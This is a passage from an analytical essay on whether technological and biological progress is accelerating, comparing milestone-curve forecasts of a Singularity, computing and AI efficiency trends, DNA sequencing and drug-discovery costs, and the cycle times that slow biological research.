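Biologists have a more definite measure, the length of an organism's functional DNA, not counting repeats. Total DNA wouldn't work, because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than people do. In *Life Before Earth* (2013), the geneticist Alexei Sharov and the theoretical biologist Richard Gordon plot the length of functional DNA on a logarithmic scale against the date when each major group of organisms arose. The points lie close to a straight line, with the length doubling every 376 million years. Sharov and Gordon compare this with a doubling time of 18 months for computers, which is 250 million times shorter. Moravec's ratio, based on neurons and computer memory, was ten million.

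Extended backwards, the line reaches a single pair of DNA letters about 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so Sharov and Gordon conclude that life began elsewhere and arrived here as bacterial spores. Other biologists have suggested that the earliest evolution was unusually fast, which would mean the line bends before the data begin. Sharov and Gordon reply that the first living systems should have evolved more slowly, because they had neither a basic metabolism nor a way to copy long molecules from a template. If the line did bend early on, it may also bend in the future.

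The measure also fails for recent evolution, because it gives a mouse the same complexity as a human. Sharov and Gordon therefore switch to other carriers of information, such as brains, language, books and the Internet, and estimate that human "functional complexity" doubles about every 20 years. The fall in doubling time from 376 million years to 20 years coincides with this change in what they measure.

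In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson compares stars, organisms, societies and machines using a single quantity, the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. It ranges from 0.01 to 100 ergs for stars and galaxies and from 1,000 to 100,000 ergs for plants and animals. It is about 40,000 ergs for hunter-gatherer societies, 500,000 for the average modern citizen and 100 million for a military jet.

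This quantity covers both biology and technology, but it misses most of the progress in computing. By Chaisson's figures, it rose from 64,000 for ENIAC, a 1940s computer, to 280,000 for a recent laptop, a little over fourfold. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, calculations per dollar rose about two-billion-fold between 1950 and 2000. A jet also scores far higher than a human brain, and Chaisson cautions that he is measuring complexity, which is not necessarily intelligence. He finds that the quantity has risen faster than exponentially for people and machines together. He expects a technological singularity, but as one of many turning points, no more fundamental than the origin of life or the birth of language.

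A third approach is to count important events. In 2002, the forecaster Theodore Modis compiled a list of 28 milestones, running from the Big Bang through the first stone tools to the Internet. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) explains how he turned them into a curve. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then inversely proportional to that time, so closely spaced milestones mean rapid change. Kurzweil reproduced the list in his 2005 book as evidence that the Singularity was near, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion from it.

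Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, put the same list on a calendar. He divided one by the number of years between each milestone and the next, which gives a rate in milestones per year, and then searched for the curve that fitted best. With *t* as the calendar year, the result was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

The formula is a hyperbola that accounts for 99.9% of the variation. It gives a rate of one milestone per century in the 1820s and an infinite rate in 2029. A separate list of milestones by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave nearly the same formula, with the rate becoming infinite in 2027.

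### Why the same data fit different curves

The main candidates differ in whether and how the doubling time changes. In the table, *X* is the growing quantity, *g* and *n* are constants, and *L* is a constant ceiling.

| Curve | Growth law | Doubling time | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | X′ = g · X | Constant | Steady multiplication, with no special date |
| Double exponential | X′ = g · e^(nt) · X | Shrinks but never reaches zero | Ever faster growth, finite at every date |
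| Hyperbolic | X′ = g · X² | Halves with every doubling | Infinity at a fixed date, so the law must fail first |
| S-shaped (logistic) | X′ = g · X · (1 − X/L) | Lengthens until growth stops | A plateau at L |

An S-shaped curve is almost exponential while it is far below its ceiling, because the term X/L is close to zero. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially double with each step, but one has a ceiling of 1,000. After five steps they stand at 32 and 31, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide, so data from those steps would support a forecast of either curve. After ten steps they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970.

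Exponential and hyperbolic curves can also be similar for a while. On Korotayev's hyperbola, the rate doubles each time the time left before the singularity halves. In 2001, with 28 years left, the next doubling would have taken 14 years, close to Kurzweil's doubling time of a decade. In 2019, with ten years left, it would have taken five.

Modis fitted an S-shaped curve and an exponential curve to his milestones. Both described the data about equally well, except that the exponential overestimated the latest point. The S-shaped curve was 50.1% complete at the last milestone, so its upper half is a forecast, and the data contain very little evidence that growth will slow. The S-shaped curve places the next milestones in about 2033, 2078 and 2146, whereas the exponential places them in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021.

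Modis says that none of those five occurred, because nothing since has matched the Internet, the discovery of DNA's structure or nuclear energy. This counts heavily against the exponential fit, but it depends on his own judgment of what qualifies as a milestone. Someone who ranks the AI systems of the 2020s with the Internet would say that one milestone has arrived, later than the exponential curve predicts but earlier than the S-shaped curve does.

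Modis's curve is exponential when plotted against each milestone's number on his list, but hyperbolic in calendar time. Each gap between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before. These gaps add up to a finite total, so infinitely many milestones would have occurred before 2022. Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling a hyperbolic pattern exponential, and the choice of axis makes this easy to do. A straight line on a graph of logarithms against the logarithm of "years ago" is also a hyperbola or a similar power law, which reaches its limit at the present day, although Chaisson describes such lines as exponential.

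Korotayev doesn't expect a Singularity in 2029 either. He cites as a precedent a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and colleagues showed that world population had followed a hyperbola for nearly two thousand years, a curve that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Population followed the curve until the early 1970s and then fell below it. For 2020, Korotayev's version of the formula gives about 31 billion people, roughly four times the real number. Like Sandberg, he takes the infinity as a sign that the trend has to break around that time, and he thinks technological and economic growth began to slow around the same time as population growth.

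The real disagreement lies in his explanation of the link with population. More people means more inventors, whose inventions allow more people to live. The mathematician Alexey Fomin, whose calculations Korotayev reports, found that population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 from each of Panov's milestones to the next, while the gaps between them shrank by about the same factor. If the number of inventors drove the acceleration, slower population growth should end it, unless something other than people can invent. AI that does research would restore the feedback, but a list of past milestones contains no evidence on whether AI can do so.

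### Choosing and recording milestones

All of this assumes that the acceleration is real. The computer scientist Peter Turney believes that it is, but in *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* (1999) he lists three reasons for doubt: we have better records of the recent past, there are now more people to innovate, and someone has to decide which innovations are important enough to count. The first reason resembles the interval effect.

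These problems are serious for milestone lists, because a simple habit in choosing events would produce Korotayev's formula. Suppose that each milestone is half as far from 2029 as the one before. At a distance of *x* years, the gap to the next milestone is x/2, so the rate is 2/x, and Korotayev's fitted constant is 2.054. A historian who picks a few events from the last century, a few from the last thousand years, a few from the last ten thousand and so on will produce roughly this pattern, whatever happened in history. The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because each rate is calculated from a gap that is also part of the distance to the final date, so the two are bound to be related.

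Korotayev himself had "serious doubts" of this kind and objected to how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events. He changed his mind because the two had worked independently and still produced nearly identical curves. Modis relied on Western sources and Panov mostly on Russian ones, they had no source in common, and only one milestone has roughly the same name and date on both lists.

That rules out copying but not a shared habit. Both authors know more about the last five thousand years than about the five million before them, and both treated the present as the endpoint of the story. If lists that disagree about which events mattered produce the same curve, the curve may depend on how people space events rather than on the events themselves. The predicted date of the Singularity also seems to depend on when the list ends. Panov's method, which he presented in 2003, gave 2004.

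The genome data provide a partial check. In Korotayev's formula, the rate of milestones rises tenfold between 20 million and 2 million years ago. At Sharov and Gordon's pace, genome complexity would have grown by about 3% in that time. Modis's milestones for this period are the first orangutan, the split between chimpanzees and humans, and the first stone tools, and each counts as much as the origin of life. His list starts with all living things and narrows to our own ancestors. A list that narrowed to beetles instead would include different events and might not show any acceleration.

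Turney wanted evidence that doesn't depend on such choices. He first showed by simulation that an increase in evolvability, the capacity to evolve, can accelerate evolution. Each simulated genome had 50 pairs of bits. In each pair, one bit counted toward matching a target, and the other determined only whether the first could mutate. Turney changed a tenth of the target after every 8,000 births. Although the second kind of bit couldn't make an organism fitter, the share that allowed mutation rose from about half to 95% over five million births. The population also came to improve more between target changes.

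This is a possible mechanism for Kurzweil's first step, but it works only under certain conditions. If the target changes too rarely, organisms do better by locking in what works, and if it changes too often, they can't keep up. In the simulation, the rise also stopped at 95%. Turney thinks it could continue without limit if genomes were free to grow.

He then proposed three tests on the fossil record. If evolution has been accelerating, then

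- life should have spread into empty territory at an increasing rate;
- recovery from mass extinctions and other catastrophes should have become quicker;
- species should last for less time on average, because newer ones displace them sooner.

None of these requires anyone to rank innovations, and the last is especially useful because several rival theories of long-term trends predict that later species should last longer. Imperfect records would still affect it, because a species with few surviving fossils seems to have lived for a shorter time than it did. Poor early records should therefore make ancient species look short-lived. This bias works against Turney's prediction, so a clear fall in lifespans would be good evidence for it.

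For technology, Turney suggests measuring how soon products become obsolete, with a correction for population growth. This is harder than in biology because technologies don't form species and it is often unclear when one has ended. Turney wants to remove the effect of having more inventors, to see whether innovation itself has become faster, while Korotayev regards the growing number of inventors as part of what drives the acceleration.

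### From one technology to a whole civilisation

Computing has much better records than evolution, but a trend in one technology needn't hold for a whole civilisation. Critics usually object that every technology eventually levels off. Kurzweil agrees, but says that progress as a whole continues because a new S-shaped curve replaces each old one. Computing had already passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected flat circuits to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional ones to replace them.

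Four successful handovers are evidence about computing but weaker evidence for a general law, since computing attracts attention because it kept improving. Chaisson already sees signs that engines and aircraft are levelling off, as measured by energy flow. Kurzweil answers that his law covers all technology but is easiest to measure in information technology, and he adds sequencing, communications, memory and miniaturisation to his examples. These examples still leave out housing, farming and most of medicine.

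In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of AI forecasts, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) trace the idea of one accelerating curve back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction. They argue that Kurzweil and Modis disagree about which model to use but share a more doubtful belief, that one kind of curve can describe very different histories. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the Internet and expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%. Modis had offered the forecast only as a rough indication. Internet use cannot exceed 100%, but nobody knows whether technological progress has a maximum, or what it would be.

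Fisher and Severini describe progress as a race between innovations and bottlenecks rather than as a curve. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, and is steady if the two multiply at the same rate. If each innovation makes the next one easier, the result is something like a Singularity. They cite economists who found that the productivity of research halves about every thirteen years in fields that include computer chips, farming and cancer. At that rate, research effort has to double every thirteen years to keep growth constant. Kurzweil's model of computing has no term for this decline in research productivity.

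They conclude that the main questions are "not liable to scientific proof" and that people who expect AI to transform society must make a strong case for it. This is persuasive against anyone who calls the outcome destiny, as Kurzweil has. It is too strong as a general verdict, because researchers can measure whether AI is making research cheaper. Forecasters also don't need to believe in an unbroken exponential trend. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machines that can design better machines, and it would hold even if past change had never accelerated.

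Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in the trend can help sustain it, because companies and states that think advanced AI is inevitable will race to build it first. Kurzweil mentions a similar idea about chips. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, described their steady improvement as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Such a trend can be very regular for decades, but it lasts only while people keep paying for the improvements.

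### Erden's missing mechanism

In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Zeki Doruk Erden (2025) sees the Singularity as a continuation of the rise in complexity since life began, but he takes no position on the shape of the curve. In his view, both evolution and technology accelerate by reusing what already works. Animals build new organs by combining old cellular processes in new ways, and inventors combine existing devices. AI could drive the next stage if it could build a better model of the world, use it to act more effectively, and add what it learns from those actions to the model.

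Erden thought that the AI of early 2025 could not run this cycle. A neural network trained on something new tends to lose what it learned before, unless its developers also retrain it on the old material. He also argued that no model can learn from data that don't exist, which severely limits a system meant to expand human knowledge. He saw no path from such systems to repeated self-improvement, and remarked that people rarely mentioned an AI-driven Singularity as a relevant prospect. He proposed new designs modelled on how organisms develop, with stable modules that a system could recombine and extend without damaging them.

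Parts of this have dated quickly. By October 2026, both Altman and Clark had said that the Singularity was under way. AI has also produced knowledge that was not in anyone's data. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

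The evidence on AI self-improvement is mixed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

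Erden's point about forgetting may still hold for a single network, but it matters less than he supposed. Developers can train each new model on what the last one helped to discover, so knowledge accumulates even if no individual model learns continuously. Kurzweil's first step requires only that one stage supply the tools for the next. AI now supplies tools for its own development, though people still direct most of the work.

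## How fast do biological technologies improve compared with computing?

A timeline from the first cells to the computer has to use different measures along the way. Individual technologies are easier to compare because people have recorded their prices for decades. Measured by price, some biological tools have improved faster than computer chips for years at a time. Over roughly the same decades, the number of new medicines per research dollar kept falling. A forecaster who cites only one of these trends can overstate or understate biological progress.

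### Reading DNA, writing it and mapping brains

The longest good record comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracks what the DNA sequencing centres it funds spend to read a million bases (the letters of DNA) at a set quality, and to sequence a whole human-sized genome. A genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $525 in May 2022, when the series ends. The cost fell 180,000-fold in under 21 years, halving every 14 months on average. Under the usual version of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. If the cost of a genome had halved every two years, it would still have been about $74,000 in 2022.

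The cost fell very unevenly. Between 2001 and October 2007 it halved about every 20 months, to $7.1 million. It then halved every five months for four years, reaching $7,700 in October 2011, and since then it has halved only about every 33 months. The fast period began when laboratories replaced the older Sanger method with machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* places the steepest drop in 2008, when the cost of a genome fell from around $3 million in January to around $750,000 later in the year.

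Sequencing therefore owes its reputation for rapid improvement largely to one change of method. More than half of the halvings in cost since 2001 happened between 2007 and 2011, and from 2011 to 2022 sequencing improved more slowly than Moore's law. A forecaster who extended the 2007–2011 trend would have expected sequencing a genome to cost about a hundredth of a cent by 2022.

Companies now advertise genomes for less than $100, but these prices aren't comparable with the NHGRI series, which counts a much broader range of costs. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* explains that the industry's "$1,000 genome" counted only the chemical reagents, leaving out labour, sample preparation, analysis, data storage and the machine itself. Putting a $100 genome after NHGRI's $525 would show a fivefold improvement, but some of that would come only from the change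 in accounting. Inflation matters less. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the figures aren't adjusted for it, but American prices rose by only about two thirds while sequencing costs fell 180,000-fold.

Writing DNA has improved much more slowly than reading it. The physicist Rob Carlson began plotting the productivity of both technologies in 2003, and such graphs are now called Carlson curves. A synthetic gene cost roughly ten dollars per base pair around 2000 and roughly ten cents by the late 2010s, so the price halved about every two and a half to three years. At ten cents, writing the three billion base pairs of a human genome would cost $300 million before assembly, more than half a million times the cost of reading them.

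Methods for mapping the wiring of a brain have improved more slowly still. They interest forecasters because a complete map would be one step towards copying a brain in software. Biologists published the first map of a whole nervous system in 1986, for a roundworm with 302 neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the cost of that work at about $16,500 per neuron, and the cost of recent work on zebrafish at roughly $100. These figures imply that the cost halved about every five years, though comparing two such different projects gives only a rough estimate. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain over $8 trillion. Bringing the human figure down to $1 billion would take 13 more halvings, or nearly 70 years at the past pace. Another change of method, like the one in sequencing, could shorten that greatly.

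### Chips and algorithms

People often use "growth in computing" to describe three different quantities: how much hardware the world buys, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much computing a given task requires.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of about sixfold in 2023. Their research group, Epoch AI, sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Total capacity, which includes chips sold earlier, has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The two figures differ because the second covers the 2023 surge and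 measures total capacity rather than new sales.

Much of this growth is simply spending. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. To compare chips with sequencing, which NHGRI measures by cost, one has to take the spending out. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, make this possible. In their data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, performance doubled every nine months, while the cost of the hardware doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore doubled only about every three years:

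1 / (1/9 − 1/12) = 36 months

The cost of DNA sequencing has halved every 33 months since 2011, about as fast as the cost of AI hardware has fallen recently. Computing is pulling ahead because companies are buying far more of it and using it far better. Even the hardware figure depends on the task. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

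Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks this gain on a standard image-recognition task. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 program fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so together they would have cut the cost of the same result about 480-fold.

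For recent models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to build a common scale, because most tests of AI become too easy within a few years. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one capability number for each model. They then assumed that

C = k · ln(F) + b

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the number of operations used to train it, *k* is how much capability extra computing buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models in one generation share a training recipe, so differences between them should come from computing alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

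e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

That is a halving in less than five months, but the estimate is very uncertain. Because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects, and plausible values give anything from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable ones, gives about a ninefold improvement a year.

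A single yearly factor may also be the wrong description. Some algorithms help only in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In one of his invented examples, an algorithm makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The measured rate then depends on the size of the run, and Ho and colleagues had too little data to account for this.

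Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need chips to discover better algorithms, so the two sources of progress are hard to separate.

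AI capabilities may have accelerated even as growth in chip sales slowed. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. But when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time. Later data support their finding. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the same approach, has risen faster since companies added reasoning to their models in late 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored above that faster trend.

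### Where biology and computing fall among all technologies

It is hard to tell from a few famous examples whether biology improves slowly or computing improves unusually fast. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts US patents into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job using the same science. Earlier work at MIT had measured performance over time in 30 domains and found that improvement was related to how central a domain's patents are in the citation network. The paper uses that relationship to estimate rates for the rest.

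The average technology domain improves by about 19% a year, and 83% of domains improve by less than 25%. Semiconductors improve by 42.6%, doubling in about two years. Pharmaceuticals improve by 7.1%, doubling in ten years, and work with enzymes on biological molecules improves by 5.6%, doubling in nearly thirteen. The fastest domain, networks that connect users' computers to servers, improves by 229%.

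These two biological domains improve more slowly than average, but they are much closer to a typical technology than semiconductors are. Biology's slow pace therefore needs less explanation than the comparison with chips suggests. Magee told MIT News, in *A comprehensive study of technological change*, that the domains that improve faster than chips are mostly based on software and algorithms. The study's published version (2021) gives slightly different extremes of 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment and 216% for certain systems that exchange information.

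The estimates are weakest for software and clinical medicine, the fields that matter most to this comparison. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in these fields, so the method relies on patterns learned from other technologies. It also gives each domain a single rate of improvement, which would hide a jump like the one in sequencing in 2008.

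### Cheaper tools and more expensive drugs

Medicines became more expensive to discover even as research tools improved. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved in the United States by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. They found that the number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

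The tools had improved over the same period. Scannell's team noted that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Neither improvement reversed the decline. Likely causes include the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs and the length and cost of trials in people.

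A halving every nine years is a fall of 7.4% a year, whereas Singh's team estimated that pharmaceuticals improve by 7.1% a year. These can both be right, because the patent estimate describes how well drugs perform, while Eroom's law describes the cost of finding new ones. If each new drug has to be better than the last to win approval, performance can rise while the number of new drugs per dollar falls.

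The long decline seems to have ended around 2010. Michael Ringel, Scannell and others argued in the 2020 paper *Breaking Eroom's Law* that the number of new drugs per research dollar had begun to rise again. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and an average of about 50 a year between 2018 and 2024.

Costs per drug are less encouraging. Deloitte, a consultancy that follows the largest drug companies, put the average cost of developing a drug at about $1.2 billion in 2010 and $2.2 billion in 2024, an increase of about 30% after inflation. The measures differ partly because smaller companies, which Deloitte leaves out, now develop many of the new drugs. Together, they suggest that productivity has stopped collapsing but show no sign yet of steady exponential improvement. Even if productivity had doubled since 2010, that would have reversed only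 one of roughly six earlier halvings.

Drug approvals are also a crude measure, since a cure for a fatal disease counts the same as a slightly safer painkiller. If companies turned to rare diseases, for example, approvals per dollar could rise without a matching gain in the population's health.

The table summarizes the main trends. The doubling times are approximate, and several are calculated from start and end figures rather than a fitted curve.

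| What is measured | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes read per dollar | 2001–2022 | 14 months | NHGRI |
| Genomes read per dollar, recent years only | 2011–2022 | 33 months | NHGRI |
| DNA bases written per dollar | About 2000 to the late 2010s | 2.5–3 years | Carlson curves |
| Neurons mapped per dollar | 1986 to about 2025 | 5 years | *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* |
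| New drugs per research dollar, after inflation | 1950–2010 | None (halved every 9 years) | Scannell and colleagues |
| AI supercomputer performance per hardware dollar | 2019–2025 | 3 years | Pilz and colleagues |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2024–2026 | 9 months | Juniewicz and You |
| AI training efficiency at a given capability | Up to 2025 | 5 months (very uncertain) | Ho and colleagues |

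### Instruments, products and people

The rows of this table measure different things. Sequencing cost is a rate for an instrument, drugs per dollar is a rate for a product, and neither measures effects on people, such as longer life or higher intelligence. An invented example shows how much improvement can be lost from one of these levels to the next.

Suppose that drug companies spend $50 billion a year on research and that each new drug costs $2 billion, including $100 million for sequencing. The companies then produce 25 drugs a year. Suppose also that each drug adds one day to an average lifespan of 80 years, and that the cost of sequencing halves every year for ten years while everything else stays the same.

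| Level | At the start | After ten years | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument: genomes read per $1,000 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024-fold |
| Product: new drugs per year | 25 | 26.3 | 5% more |
| Effect on people: average lifespan | 80 years | 80 years and 262 days | 0.9% longer |

Sequencing was only 5% of the cost of a drug, so making it almost free saves at most 5%. The effect on people is even smaller, because a few extra drugs add little to what medicine already does. Without any improvement in sequencing, the companies would have produced 250 drugs and added 250 days, so the thousandfold improvement gave people 12 extra days.

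The example leaves out the most promising use of cheap sequencing, helping companies choose better drug targets. Most candidate drugs fail, and companies pay for the failures as well as the successes. If better genetic evidence halved the cost per approved drug, output would double, which is still far short of a thousandfold increase. A forecaster can't tell whether this will happen from how fast sequencing improves.

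Software shortens the chain because, for many tasks, the improved program is the product. A better coding model can be used the day it is released. But an AI system that designs drugs is still at the first level of the table, and its doubling time, like that of sequencing, does not measure how much patients benefit.

Even within one level, falling cost differs from rising capability. The price of sequencing a human genome fell 180,000-fold, from $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, but the information a doctor gets from it stayed roughly the same. How useful that information is to the doctor depends on other research, such as finding out which variants cause disease.

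The same distinction applies to AI. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a year of better algorithms cuts the cost of reaching a given capability to one sixth. A developer who keeps the training budget the same instead gains about 0.3 capability units. That is a little over a quarter of the distance between GPT-4, from March 2023, which scores 1.60 on their scale, and GPT-5 at its high setting, which scores 2.65. The two measures describe the same progress but give very different impressions of how soon a machine will surpass people.

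Lower costs can raise capability if people respond by buying more. Cheap sequencing let geneticists study hundreds of thousands of people instead of hundreds, and so find variants whose effects are too small to detect in small groups. Returns diminish here too, because predictions from DNA can't explain more of the variation in a trait than genes account for. Making a study ten times as large therefore doesn't make its predictions ten times as accurate.

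## What makes biological progress slow, and can AI speed it up?

Between 2001 and 2022, the price of DNA sequencing fell faster than the price of computing, but medicines improved far more slowly. Much of this gap is due to cycle time, the time needed to make a change, test it and build on the result. Cycle time also determines how much AI can help.

### Gain per cycle and cycle time

A simple model separates two reasons for slow progress:

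rate of improvement = gain per cycle / cycle time

Each cycle may achieve little or take a long time. Running many experiments in parallel increases the gain per cycle, since the best of a hundred designs is usually better than the best of ten, but it doesn't shorten the cycle.

In natural selection, a cycle is one generation. The gain follows from the breeder's equation, which geneticists apply to wild populations as well as farm animals:

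R = h² · S

The response, *R*, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The selection differential, *S*, is the gap between the average of the individuals that become parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the trait's variation that parents reliably pass on through their genes. Suppose that beaks average 10 millimetres, the birds that breed average 11, and the heritability is 0.6. The next generation will average 10.6 millimetres. That is an increase of 0.12 millimetres a year if a generation lasts five years, or 0.6 millimetres a year if it lasts one.

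Shortening generations speeds up selective breeding more than raising more animals does. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top 10% of a population average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1% about 2.67. A breeder who raises ten times as many animals but keeps the same number as parents can select from the top 1% instead of the top 10%, which increases the gain per generation by only about 50%. Halving the generation time doubles the yearly gain. The gain per generation also shrinks eventually, because selection uses up the variation it works on.

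For a new medicine, the cycle includes tests in people. OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, according to geneticist Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). The average gain per cycle is a drug's benefit if it succeeds, multiplied by its chance of success. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% would give patients twice as many new drugs, even if trials took as long as before. But researchers who need the result of one trial to design the next drug would still wait nearly 7.5 years for it.

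*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) points out that training an AI model takes months and that its developers can run millions of copies as soon as it is ready. They can also try ideas on small models first, and failed experiments don't harm patients. If each development cycle takes six months, developers can complete fifteen in the time an average set of clinical trials takes. If each cycle improves performance by only 10%, fifteen cycles multiply it by 1.1¹⁵, or about 4.2. To keep up, a medicine would have to become about four times as good in a single step.

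### Where the time goes

Most laboratory work in biology can go only as fast as cells and organisms grow. Niko McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and human cells about once a day. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology involves copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which can take a week because each of several steps takes between a few hours and a day. Animals need weeks or months to grow, and people need about two decades. Changing an inherited trait by repeated selection also requires waiting for each generation to reproduce, unless researchers can replace some human generations with cells in culture.

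Next, the effect has to show. Some outcomes are slow because they are rare, and for these the wait depends on the size of the trial:

time to a result ≈ events needed / (participants × events per person per year)

Researchers test drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, by counting fractures among trial participants. If a trial needs 200 fractures and one participant in 200 has one each year, a trial of 10,000 people will take four years. Teslo reports that real trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Doubling the number of participants would roughly halve the wait but cost much more. Other outcomes take years to appear, so a one-year trial of any size could not show whether a treatment prevents dementia twenty years later.

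Osteoporosis also shows that a drug that is likely to work can still need a long trial. Rats with their ovaries removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their response to a drug predicts its effect in people unusually well. Phase 3 trials, the large final ones, succeed 83.7% of the time for osteoporosis, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet by Teslo's count only two osteoporosis drugs are still in late-stage development, because proving a benefit costs so much.

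A safety trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one person in a thousand. A company can recruit more people, but if a harm takes five years to appear, the trial must run at least that long to detect it. Societies choose how much of this evidence a drug needs before it goes on sale.

Regulation and organisation add delays that aren't biologically necessary. In the United States, a company typically needs an ethics board's approval and must also apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a drug in people. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start dosing about twice as fast. Regulators can also accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts the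 outcome patients care about. The effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on scattered trial data, weak funding and an opaque approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability.

It is also hard to change one part of a living thing without affecting others, which lowers the gain per cycle. One protein may take part in dozens of processes, and other proteins may partly cover for its loss. When scientists deleted the gene for a major signalling protein called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest appeared normal. Suppose a change affects ten other processes and has an 80% chance of leaving each one unharmed. The chance that it harms none is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a designer would need about nine attempts to find one harmless change. Engineers avoid much of this problem by dividing machines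 into parts they can replace independently.

### The COVID-19 vaccines as a test

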